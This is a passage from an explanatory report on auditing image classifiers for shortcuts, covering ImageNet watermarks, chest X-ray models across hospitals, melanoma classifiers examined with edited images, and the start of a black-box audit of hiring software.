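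Current models therefore still seem to make more mistakes when an object and its setting don't match, but these three tests don't show how many of those mistakes the background causes, because none of them measures a background gap. An auditor could measure one by asking a current model to name the object in Xiao and colleagues' two sets of pasted pictures, although those pictures are public and may be in the model's training data.

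### The watermark on the cartons

The method also works for cues other than backgrounds. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reported a shortcut in ImageNet that researchers had overlooked for years. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently naming a carton factory or its contact person, but none of the test pictures of cartons do. Li and colleagues added a similar transparent watermark to every picture in the test set and ran a wide range of models on the altered pictures.

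Adding a watermark lowered accuracy over all 1,000 classes by 10.7 points on average, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points on average and by 40 for ResNet-50. A watermark covers part of the picture and should make any object harder to recognize, so this rise is hard to explain unless the models use the watermark as a shortcut for identifying cartons.

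The drop in overall accuracy is weaker evidence. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so images wrongly classified as cartons can probably explain less than a third of its 26.7-point loss. Most of the other errors may come from the watermark covering the object. An auditor could separate the two effects with a control mark that covers as much of the picture but has no link to cartons, much as same-class backgrounds control for the effects of pasting.

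CLIP also had the shortcut, but to a lesser degree. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, depending on the version. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so this is a net gain of six to eight pictures. The researchers found similar watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP. The watermark is common on the web, so using a larger collection had not removed the correlation.

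### Repairs and repeat audits

Developers can repair a model that relies on backgrounds by training it on images made with the same cutting and pasting. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so the background no longer helped predict the class. The network scored 17.3 points higher on such images than one trained on the original images, but it was less accurate on ordinary photographs.

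In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated most of this work. A person marks the object in a few hundred pictures, and a small network learns to mark it in the rest. A second network fills the holes that the removed objects leave in the backgrounds. The software then combines objects and backgrounds at random to train the classifier. For the Waterbirds dataset, 287 marked pictures were enough.

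Background swapping was particularly useful when the training data contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. It raised accuracy in the worst subgroup to 92.2%, from 33.4% with ordinary training. Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular alternative that retrains only the last layer on balanced data, reached 15.1%, because it needs examples of the rare combinations. Background swapping gave much worse results when the marks left out the edges of the birds, presumably because pieces of bird stayed in the backgrounds.

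In their April 2026 comparison, Delzer and Bender tested five other correction methods with little data and very strong correlations. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited pictures to the training data to break the correlation. It was also the only one that didn't need subgroup labels for the training pictures. Bender is one of the method's developers, so a replication by another team would make the result more convincing.

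A repair can also make another shortcut worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed this with pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow. In training, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did the second object. The researchers then tried to correct the model by discarding pictures until the chosen cue no longer predicted the answer. The table shows how far accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading:

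| Cue corrected in training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop: misleading background | Drop: misleading object | Drop: both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | none | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Second object | 93.1% | 60.2 | none | 62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Correcting for the background made the model rely more on the second object, and correcting for the object made it rely more on the background. Correcting for both worked, but balancing all the combinations meant discarding about 99% of the data, because only one training picture in 400 had both a misleading background and a misleading object.

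In the same study, the effects were smaller on ImageNet. Training with varied backgrounds reduced the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while the rise in carton accuracy caused by the watermark grew from 30 to 36 points. That growth amounts to three pictures and could easily be chance. The clear evidence comes from the artificial car pictures, where the correlations are very strong. The study's own method, which trains a separate last layer for each shortcut, reduced reliance on both cues in the car pictures, but the developer has to know what the shortcuts are.

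Repairs can cause other problems. Yang and colleagues retrained an open vision-language model on pictures with misleading cues. Its accuracy on cues it hadn't seen before rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%.

A repaired model therefore needs a new audit, even if the first one was thorough. An auditor who retested the second model in the table only on backgrounds would have passed it, although its loss from a misleading object had more than tripled. The new audit should retest every cue from the first, including those the model passed, and measure ordinary accuracy again.

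An audit of the repaired classifier should also use a different kind of picture from those used in the repair. Roder and Schweighofer trained their classifier on pictures of birds pasted onto other backgrounds, and the Waterbirds test pictures were made the same way. The classifier may have learned to recognize a bird partly by its cut-out edges, and would then do worse on unedited photographs of ducks on a lawn.

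## Chest X-ray models tested at a second hospital

Medical researchers often test a model on external data, usually images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. The test requires only black-box access, and the auditor doesn't have to suspect a particular cue or edit any images. But the result is hard to interpret, because two hospitals differ in much more than their artifacts.

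### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from three US sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. They trained neural networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each network's area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC), which is the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

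| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It still did better in Indiana than the other two networks, so training on both hospitals had not made it worse there. The 0.931 is misleading, because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone.

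The pooled score is so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that simply ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80), and the rule ranks those pairs correctly. In about a quarter of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of them right by chance, which adds about 0.13 to the AUC.

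To use this rule, a network would have to recognize the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but it didn't need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the markers would not have removed the cue.

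This shows that the information was available to the pneumonia networks, but not that they used it. The table gives some reason for caution about assuming they did. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH images rarely show pneumonia, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled images. Mount Sinai's patients may simply have looked sicker, since most of the hospital's images came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

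The researchers therefore ran an experiment that changed only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate in each group at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
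| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from those hospitals. As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the pooled score for the training hospitals rose and the Indiana score fell. This is the best evidence in the study that the networks learned to use the source of the image. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval is 0.55 to 0.73 for the lowest Indiana score and 0.65 to 0.82 for the Indiana score of the network trained with equal rates.

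### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Many early datasets for detecting COVID-19 took every positive image from one source and every negative image from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from NIH. For external test data, they used two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, one with 1,596 images from patients with COVID-19 and one with 96,270 images from patients without it.

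The network did well on new images from its own dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would be a loss of half. A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on new images from its own dataset and badly on the other dataset. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in images from a single region, but the two Spanish collections covered different periods, and all the negative images came from one hospital.

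Attribution maps highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, and the image edges. Since such maps often mark cues that a model ignores, the researchers also edited the images. They swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The paper shows only one pair, in which the swapped marker multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Only four of the random patches raised the negative image's odds more, and none lowered the positive image's odds more.

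Some of the performance that remained in Spain may also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could detect a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back. If staff at both hospitals tend to X-ray sicker patients from the front, a model that relies on direction will pass the external test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but their experiments don't measure how much the network used sex or direction.

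An auditor with access to the data can also look for such cues before testing the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a model trained on the dataset could use that cue as a shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection, had problems with both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither.

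### Hip fractures and matched controls

A model can also learn cues that vary within one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its inpatient images without error. They realized only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colors. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%) than among the emergency patients (32.8%).

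Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same design could also predict all 19 other variables they tried, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, so detecting them in the images could help the network predict fractures considerably better.

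To find out whether the network relied on the bone itself, the researchers compared patients with fractures (cases) with otherwise similar patients without fractures (controls). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 cases were X-rayed on scanner A and 20 on scanner B, while a third of the controls were X-rayed on A and the rest on B. A model that detects only the scanner has an AUC of 0.73. If the auditor instead picks 100 controls, 80 from A and 20 from B, the scanner no longer predicts fractures and the same model's AUC falls to 0.5. A model that detects fractures should keep most of its AUC.

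With many variables, an exact match is seldom possible. Badgeley and colleagues therefore paired each of the 207 fracture images in their test set with the most similar remaining control, using Gower's distance, which averages the differences over all m variables:

d(i, j) = (1/m) × Σ d_k(i, j)

For a category such as the scanner, d_k is 0 if patients i and j have the same value and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, d_k is the difference between their values divided by the range in the data. If two patients were imaged on the same scanner and had both fallen recently, but were 8 years apart in age in a group whose ages span 80 years, their distance over these three variables would be (0 + 0 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.03.

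| Controls matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random controls) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the network did no better than guessing (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). An auditor who matched only on age and sex would have missed this. The table doesn't fully separate the effects of patient and hospital variables, because matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two main scanners.

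The researchers also applied matching to another hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls, even though matching could make the task harder for any model by leaving controls that resemble the cases. This model's images showed only the area around the hip joint, in much higher resolution, and its training data included more fractures. Any of these differences could explain why it performed as well without the other cues. Its data also had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict.

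Matching works only for recorded variables. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public collections of medical images lack details about scanners and hospital procedures, so an outside auditor may need the hospital's own records.

### Other explanations for a lower score

A model can perform worse at a second hospital even if it doesn't use a shortcut. The disease may be rarer there, the patients may be harder to diagnose, or the hospital may define the diagnosis differently.

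A different disease rate affects some performance measures but not others. AUC compares patients with the disease to patients without it, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each, provided the patients themselves stay similar. The share of alarms that are correct does depend on the disease rate. Zech and colleagues set their jointly trained network to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, and 49% of its alarms were correct at Mount Sinai but only 1.5% at NIH. Pneumonia was so rare at NIH that only about 2% of alarms there would have been correct even if the network had made errors at the same rates in both places. An auditor can separate out this effect by also reporting AUC, or by drawing test samples with equal disease rates.

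Differences in how hospitals label images are harder to detect. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. In the COVID-19 study, the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients might have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues relabeled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which makes different labels an unlikely explanation. It also remained when they used simpler networks.

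An auditor can check whether the second hospital's images are harder by comparing the model with one trained there. In the pneumonia table, the Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085 at NIH, but a network trained on NIH images reached only 0.750 there, 0.052 below the Mount Sinai network's AUC at home. Harder images or noisier labels could therefore account for more than half of the fall, and the remaining 0.033 could be due to chance. Easier images at the second hospital can have the opposite effect, keeping the fall small even when the model does much worse than a local one. The NIH network's AUC fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 below that of the network trained there.

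Scores also vary within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patient data from the same institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on one set and 0.67 on the other. So a similar fall between two hospitals might have little to do with the change of hospital.

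If these checks don't fully explain the drop in performance, the auditor can look for a specific shortcut by matching on suspected variables or by editing the image, as with the swapped markers. Matching is more practical for variables that affect the whole image, such as the scanner model.

### Failures hidden by a good average

A model can also perform well on average at the second hospital but badly on many patients there. Jarvis (2026) reports in the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The research, which an MIT team presented at NeurIPS 2025, supports a somewhat narrower claim.

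In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks to separate chest X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without one. The X-rays came from four public collections, CheXpert, ChestX-ray8, PadChest and VinDr-CXR. They then tested the networks on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. Networks that were more accurate on the original four collections were usually more accurate on MIMIC-CXR too, with a correlation of 0.86. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and many have taken it as a sign that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

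The team then used a method called OODSelect to search for a part of the test set in which the pattern reverses. It gives each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights to minimize

corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ × (S − Σ s_j)²

The researchers calculate the correlation across the networks. S is the number of images they want to select, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer. They checked each selection on networks they had not used in the search.

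Networks with higher accuracy at the first hospital tended to have lower accuracy on a selection of 55,000 X-rays, about three quarters of the test set (correlation −0.60). This is a trend across many networks, so the best one wasn't necessarily the least accurate on those images. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better networks lost. Suppose network A is right on 78% of 75 patients and 96% of another 25, while network B is right on 80% of both groups. A has the better average (82.5% against 80%), but B is slightly better for three quarters of the patients.

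A search for bad results tends to find some, so OODSelect's selections need to be compared with others. Random selections of images kept a strong positive correlation. The images that networks most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just collecting difficult images. The negative correlation changed in strength but remained when the search and the check used different families of networks. In other datasets, the selections with a correlation of −0.3 or below were smaller. They made up about half of a set of online comments, 25% and 40% of the tissue images from two hospitals, and 6% of a set of sketches.

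Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, but OODSelect doesn't identify a cue. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, and in how often medical devices and certain conditions of the lining around the lungs appeared. Different labeling rules could also produce a reversal. If the second hospital labeled some kinds of image differently, a network that had learned the home labels more accurately would get more of those images wrong. The comparison with difficult images does not rule out this explanation.

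This search used 1,800 models. An outside auditor usually has only one and can't run it, but the team has released its selections, so an auditor can test a model on them. For a hospital's own data, the practical alternative is to report results by scanner, department and patient group, with the number of patients in each.

### When a test set can reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen also led related work at Stanford. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many standard tests can't reveal reliance on spurious correlations, because the correlations that help in the training data also help in the test data. An earlier paper from the group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if the link between the spurious cue and the answer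 reverses or weakens enough in the test data.

How weak is enough depends on the models. Consider again a model that is right on 98% of images where the cue agrees with the answer and 70% of the rest, and another that is right on 95% of both:

| Share of images where the cue agrees with the answer | Model with the shortcut | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (home) | 96.9% | 95% |
| 92% | 95.8% | 95% |
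| 80% | 92.4% | 95% |
| 20% | 75.6% | 95% |

At a hospital where the share is 92%, the model with the shortcut still ranks higher. The ranking changes only when the share falls below about 89%. If most models that rely on the cue gain accuracy from it both at the hospital where they were trained and in the test data, their accuracies in the two settings will have a strong positive correlation, known as accuracy on the line. Such a correlation is therefore a warning about the test set, though the MIT results suggest that part of the set may still be useful.

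The Stanford team examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of tests, and found that most of them had this problem. *Spawrious (2023)*, which introduced its own test set, makes a similar point about a WILDS dataset of satellite images. The dataset's test images are several years newer than its training images, but they don't reverse the correlations in the training data. By contrast, in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings (2021)*, clinical models that relied on a very strong spurious correlation did worse than chance when the researchers reversed it. *SpurBreast (2025)* describes breast MRI models trained on images in which the scanner's magnetic field strength correlated with the diagnosis. The models scored close to 100% on validation images with the same correlation and about 50% on the test images.

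An auditor should therefore choose the second hospital with the suspected cue in mind, but some cues are common to most hospitals. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example that models for detecting a collapsed lung can learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes will appear together at any hospital that X-rays patients after treatment, so such a model could pass at ten hospitals. The auditor needs X-rays from patients with a collapsed lung who don't yet have a tube, and could find them in the emergency department of the hospital that supplied the training data.

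## Skin-lesion classifiers examined with edited images and dermatologists

In a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on images of the same moles with and without the violet ink that doctors use to mark skin before surgery. The classifier was a commercial neural network certified as a medical device in Europe. The study changed only the ink, whereas testing a model at a second hospital changes many things about the images at once.

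### Moles with and without surgical ink

The sample contained 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it does not flag.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% (22 of 23) | 84.1% (90 of 107) |
| With ink | 100% (23 of 23) | 45.8% (49 of 107) |
| Cropped to the mole | 100% (23 of 23) | 97.2% (104 of 107) |

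With ink, the classifier flagged 58 of the 107 benign moles, up from 17 without it. It also flagged the one melanoma it had missed, but only because ink tended to raise its melanoma scores. These totals show only the net change, so ink changed the result for at least 41 benign moles (38%).

Suppose doctors in a clinic check 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. Without ink, the classifier would flag about 19 melanomas and 156 benign moles, so 11% of its alarms would be correct. With ink on every mole, it would flag all 20 melanomas and about 531 benign moles, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

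Doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so ink was probably more common in the training images of melanomas. Specificity was also higher on the cropped images than on the full images without ink, so something else around the moles may have caused false alarms, but a test of ink can't show what it was.

### Five classifiers and how the auditors obtained them

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, looked for such cues without a list of suspects. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The team included all three authors of the earlier study of COVID-19 X-ray classifiers. It audited five classifiers:

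| Classifier | What it is | How the auditors got it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | A copy of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the same data | Downloaded the public model |
| ModelDerm 2018 | An academic classifier; a later version has European certification | Downloaded the public model |
| Scanoma | A smartphone app for the public | Extracted the model from the Android app |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | A smartphone app for the public | Extracted the model from the Android app |
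| SIIM-ISIC | A smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Retrained 3 networks in place of the original 90 |

The auditors had white-box access to all five classifiers, which their method requires. They could extract the models from the two apps because those models run on the user's phone, but they couldn't do this with a model that stays on a company's server. The developers of several other classifiers declined to share their models, and ModelDerm's developers declined to share their latest version. The audit of SIIM-ISIC is only indirect evidence about the competition winner.

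The auditors used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the skin's surface, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Both sets contained only melanomas and benign growths that resemble them.

### Editing a lesion until the answer changes

For each classifier and each kind of image, the auditors trained a neural network called a generator to edit the images. The generator receives an image x and a whole number c from 0 to 9, which stands for a tenth of the classifier's output range. If f is the classifier and G is the generator, training pushes G toward

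f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05

For c = 0, the edited image should get a melanoma score of about 0.05, and for c = 9 a score of about 0.95. Two further conditions restrict the edits. One is that another network, trained to distinguish edited images from real ones, should fail to do so. The other is that the generator should be able to undo its own work. If the original image's score falls in range c, then for any other target c′

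G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x

This keeps the edited lesion recognizable as the same lesion. The auditors chose the condition's weight by looking at the results, lowering it from 100 to 3, where they could see the changes but the images still resembled the originals.

In one example, the Scanoma app gave a lesion a melanoma score of 0.82. The generator made a "benign" version that scored 0.08 and a "malignant" version that scored 0.94. The benign version had lighter, more even pigmentation and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

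The dermatologists compared the two edited versions with each other instead of with the original. This controlled for marks left by the editing, as the same-class backgrounds did in the object-recognition tests.

An editor can also change features that the classifier ignores. The auditors adapted an older technique that compared edited images only with real images that had received the target score, so it rewarded any change that correlated with that score. To test their correction, they took a classifier whose training images had no red dots and added a red dot to every melanoma in the editor's training data. The older version of the editor altered the dot, although the classifier would not have learned to use it, while the corrected version left it unchanged.

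### Counting the dermatologists' descriptions

Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined the pairs. They first rejected images with visible editing faults, and software removed pairs whose two versions did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. The auditors kept only lesions that passed for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Using the same lesions for every classifier makes the classifiers easier to compare, but it may favor lesions that are easy to edit.

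For each pair, the dermatologists said which version looked more like a melanoma and listed what differed. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to be malignant. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list, and for the remaining pairs the dermatologists could choose from the list or add something new. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

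Let s(e, i) be 1 if dermatologist e recorded a given difference in pair i, such as more hair in the benign version, and 0 otherwise. The score for that difference is

score = Σ s(e, i) / (number of dermatologists × number of pairs)

Suppose the two dermatologists each look at 100 pairs from one classifier, making 200 assessments in total. They record more hair in the benign version 60 times and in the malignant version 20 times, which gives scores of 0.30 and 0.10. The auditors assigned a direction to a feature if one score was more than twice the other, so hair would count as a sign of a benign lesion in this example.

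### Features that made medical sense and features that didn't

The auditors compared the results with the dermatology literature and the opinions of two dermatologists.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Toward melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sensible |
| More colors in the lesion | Usually toward melanoma | Sensible |
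| Irregular network of pigment lines | Toward melanoma in DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Sensible |
| Blue-white haze over the lesion | Toward melanoma, mainly in SIIM-ISIC | Sensible |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Debatable |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually toward benign in dermoscopic images | Probably irrelevant |
| Grooves in surrounding skin | Toward benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Probably irrelevant |
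| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | Almost certainly undesirable |

Darker lesion pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image. ModelDerm responded to it in the opposite direction only on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data.

The pink tint was the one feature the auditors could easily check on its own. They shifted the color of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, and pinker versions got lower melanoma scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the edited pairs had suggested. This is good evidence that differences in lighting or camera settings can change these classifiers' answers. The auditors had no reliable way to change most other features, such as the pigment network, without changing others too.

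In the clinical photographs, darker skin around the lesion was consistently associated with higher melanoma scores. The edited images can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone, lighting or both. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports that follow-up tests gave different results depending on how the researchers brightened or darkened the images. Either explanation could put patients with dark skin at a disadvantage, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

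Expert judgment of a cue can change, as it did with the brown spots. In the 2023 preprint, the auditors found no literature establishing any feature of the surrounding skin as a sign that dermatologists commonly use. The spots may indicate sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. In 2024, DeGrave cited a study in which sun damage was more common around melanomas than around benign moles. The spots could therefore be relevant to the task even if most doctors don't use them. But if the same spots push two classifiers' predictions in opposite directions, at least one classifier is using them incorrectly.

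The two dermatologists were also co-authors of the audit. Hiding the classifier and the direction of the edit from them protected their descriptions from bias, but not the later decision about which features were legitimate. A separate panel could have made that decision from the list of features alone.

### What the counts can't measure

The counts are rough. DeGrave reports that the dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in what direction, but not on how often it appeared. A specialist in dermoscopy might have noticed other features, and another team might have grouped the descriptions differently.

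A frequent difference may also have little influence on the classifier. If the generator darkens the lesion and removes hair in the same image, both changes are counted, but the count doesn't show how much each contributed or whether they work only together. Generators of this type also struggle to change large shapes, so the audit could easily miss a classifier's reliance on lesion size.

The audit can also miss rare cues, because the generator learns from ordinary images of lesions. DeGrave notes that the audit reveals little about things that seldom appear in those images, such as stitches. It could miss surgical ink for the same reason, so an auditor who suspects ink should still test its effect directly, as Winkler and colleagues did.

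### Audits with newer image generators

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step and generally produce more realistic pictures. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses one to add a disease to real chest X-rays from a written request, such as "right upper lobe mass". Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, though the study didn't include real X-rays for comparison. The researchers then tested four existing classifiers on normal X-rays before and after the edit. Adding one disease also raised the classifiers' scores for others, which suggests that they treat any sign of illness as evidence of many diseases.

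The size of that effect is uncertain because the image editor also added diseases that nobody had requested. For most requests that didn't include an enlarged heart, 35% to 50% of the images showed one anyway, and when the request was for fluid in the lungs, 92% did. A classifier that reports an enlarged heart in one of these images may therefore be right. Cooke and colleagues also compared edited images with unedited ones, so traces of the editing could have affected the scores.

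*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to microscope images of tumors. Laboratories stain tissue before they photograph it, and a classifier could use differences in the stain as a shortcut. The researchers edited images to change the predictions of a classifier for a genetic feature of colorectal cancer, and separated changes in stain from changes in tissue structure. Structure accounted for most of the shift in predictions, which is reassuring about this classifier. But the team had built its classifiers on features from its own image editor, and an outside auditor would usually have to examine a model built on different features.

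*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier or the generator's tendencies. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained a diffusion model with seven controls, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. When they turned up the pigmentation control, a separate network that scores the seven features showed an increase of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation and 7.2 in blue-white haze.

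To test whether the audit could still identify the right feature, the researchers trained 16 classifiers to detect one known feature each. The training images with and without that feature were similar in the other six features. The audit identified the correct feature for all 16 classifiers, while the researchers' version of TCAV, the concept test from the X-ray experiments, identified it for 11. An earlier pair of test classifiers had failed the researchers' rule. One was supposed to detect the blue-white haze, which was so rare that the two groups of training images differed more in their blood vessels than in the haze.

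They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses. Some of these also gave statistically significant responses, and 11 of the 18 responded most to pigmentation. An auditor therefore needs to compare the size of a classifier's response with the responses of classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses.

The real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly. Turning pigmentation from its lowest to its highest setting raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection of images and all six trained on another. In the first group, the average increase was 3.12 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a 10% probability of melanoma to about 72%. Changing only the overall color of the image also affected the scores.

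These results support the 2023 findings on pigmentation and color. The evidence is limited because Rahman and colleagues trained all the classifiers themselves, used small images and had no dermatologist examine the edits. All seven controls concern the lesion itself, so the study didn't test the 2023 findings about hair, grooves and brown spots on the surrounding skin.

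## Hiring software audited from outside

Most of the methods used on the skin-lesion classifiers need white-box access. Hiring software usually runs on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can only submit applications and read the scores. Two audits, one of video interviews and one of resumes and online profiles, used only this limited access and had no help from the vendors.

### The bookshelf experiment

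Retorio, a company in Munich, sells software that scores job applicants' personalities from short videos of them answering interview questions. It uses the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In February 2021, the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published an investigation of the software.

Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide to investigating algorithms, describes the method. The journalists made several hundred clips. An actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, always with the same words and in the same style. Video producers also edited recordings of a larger and more diverse group of people. Each comparison changed only one factor. The results sometimes differed considerably, and the software attributed completely different traits to the same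 person depending on the background. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* (2021) gives more detail:

| Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Bookshelf or picture behind an Asian man | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |
| Glasses on the actress | Less conscientious |
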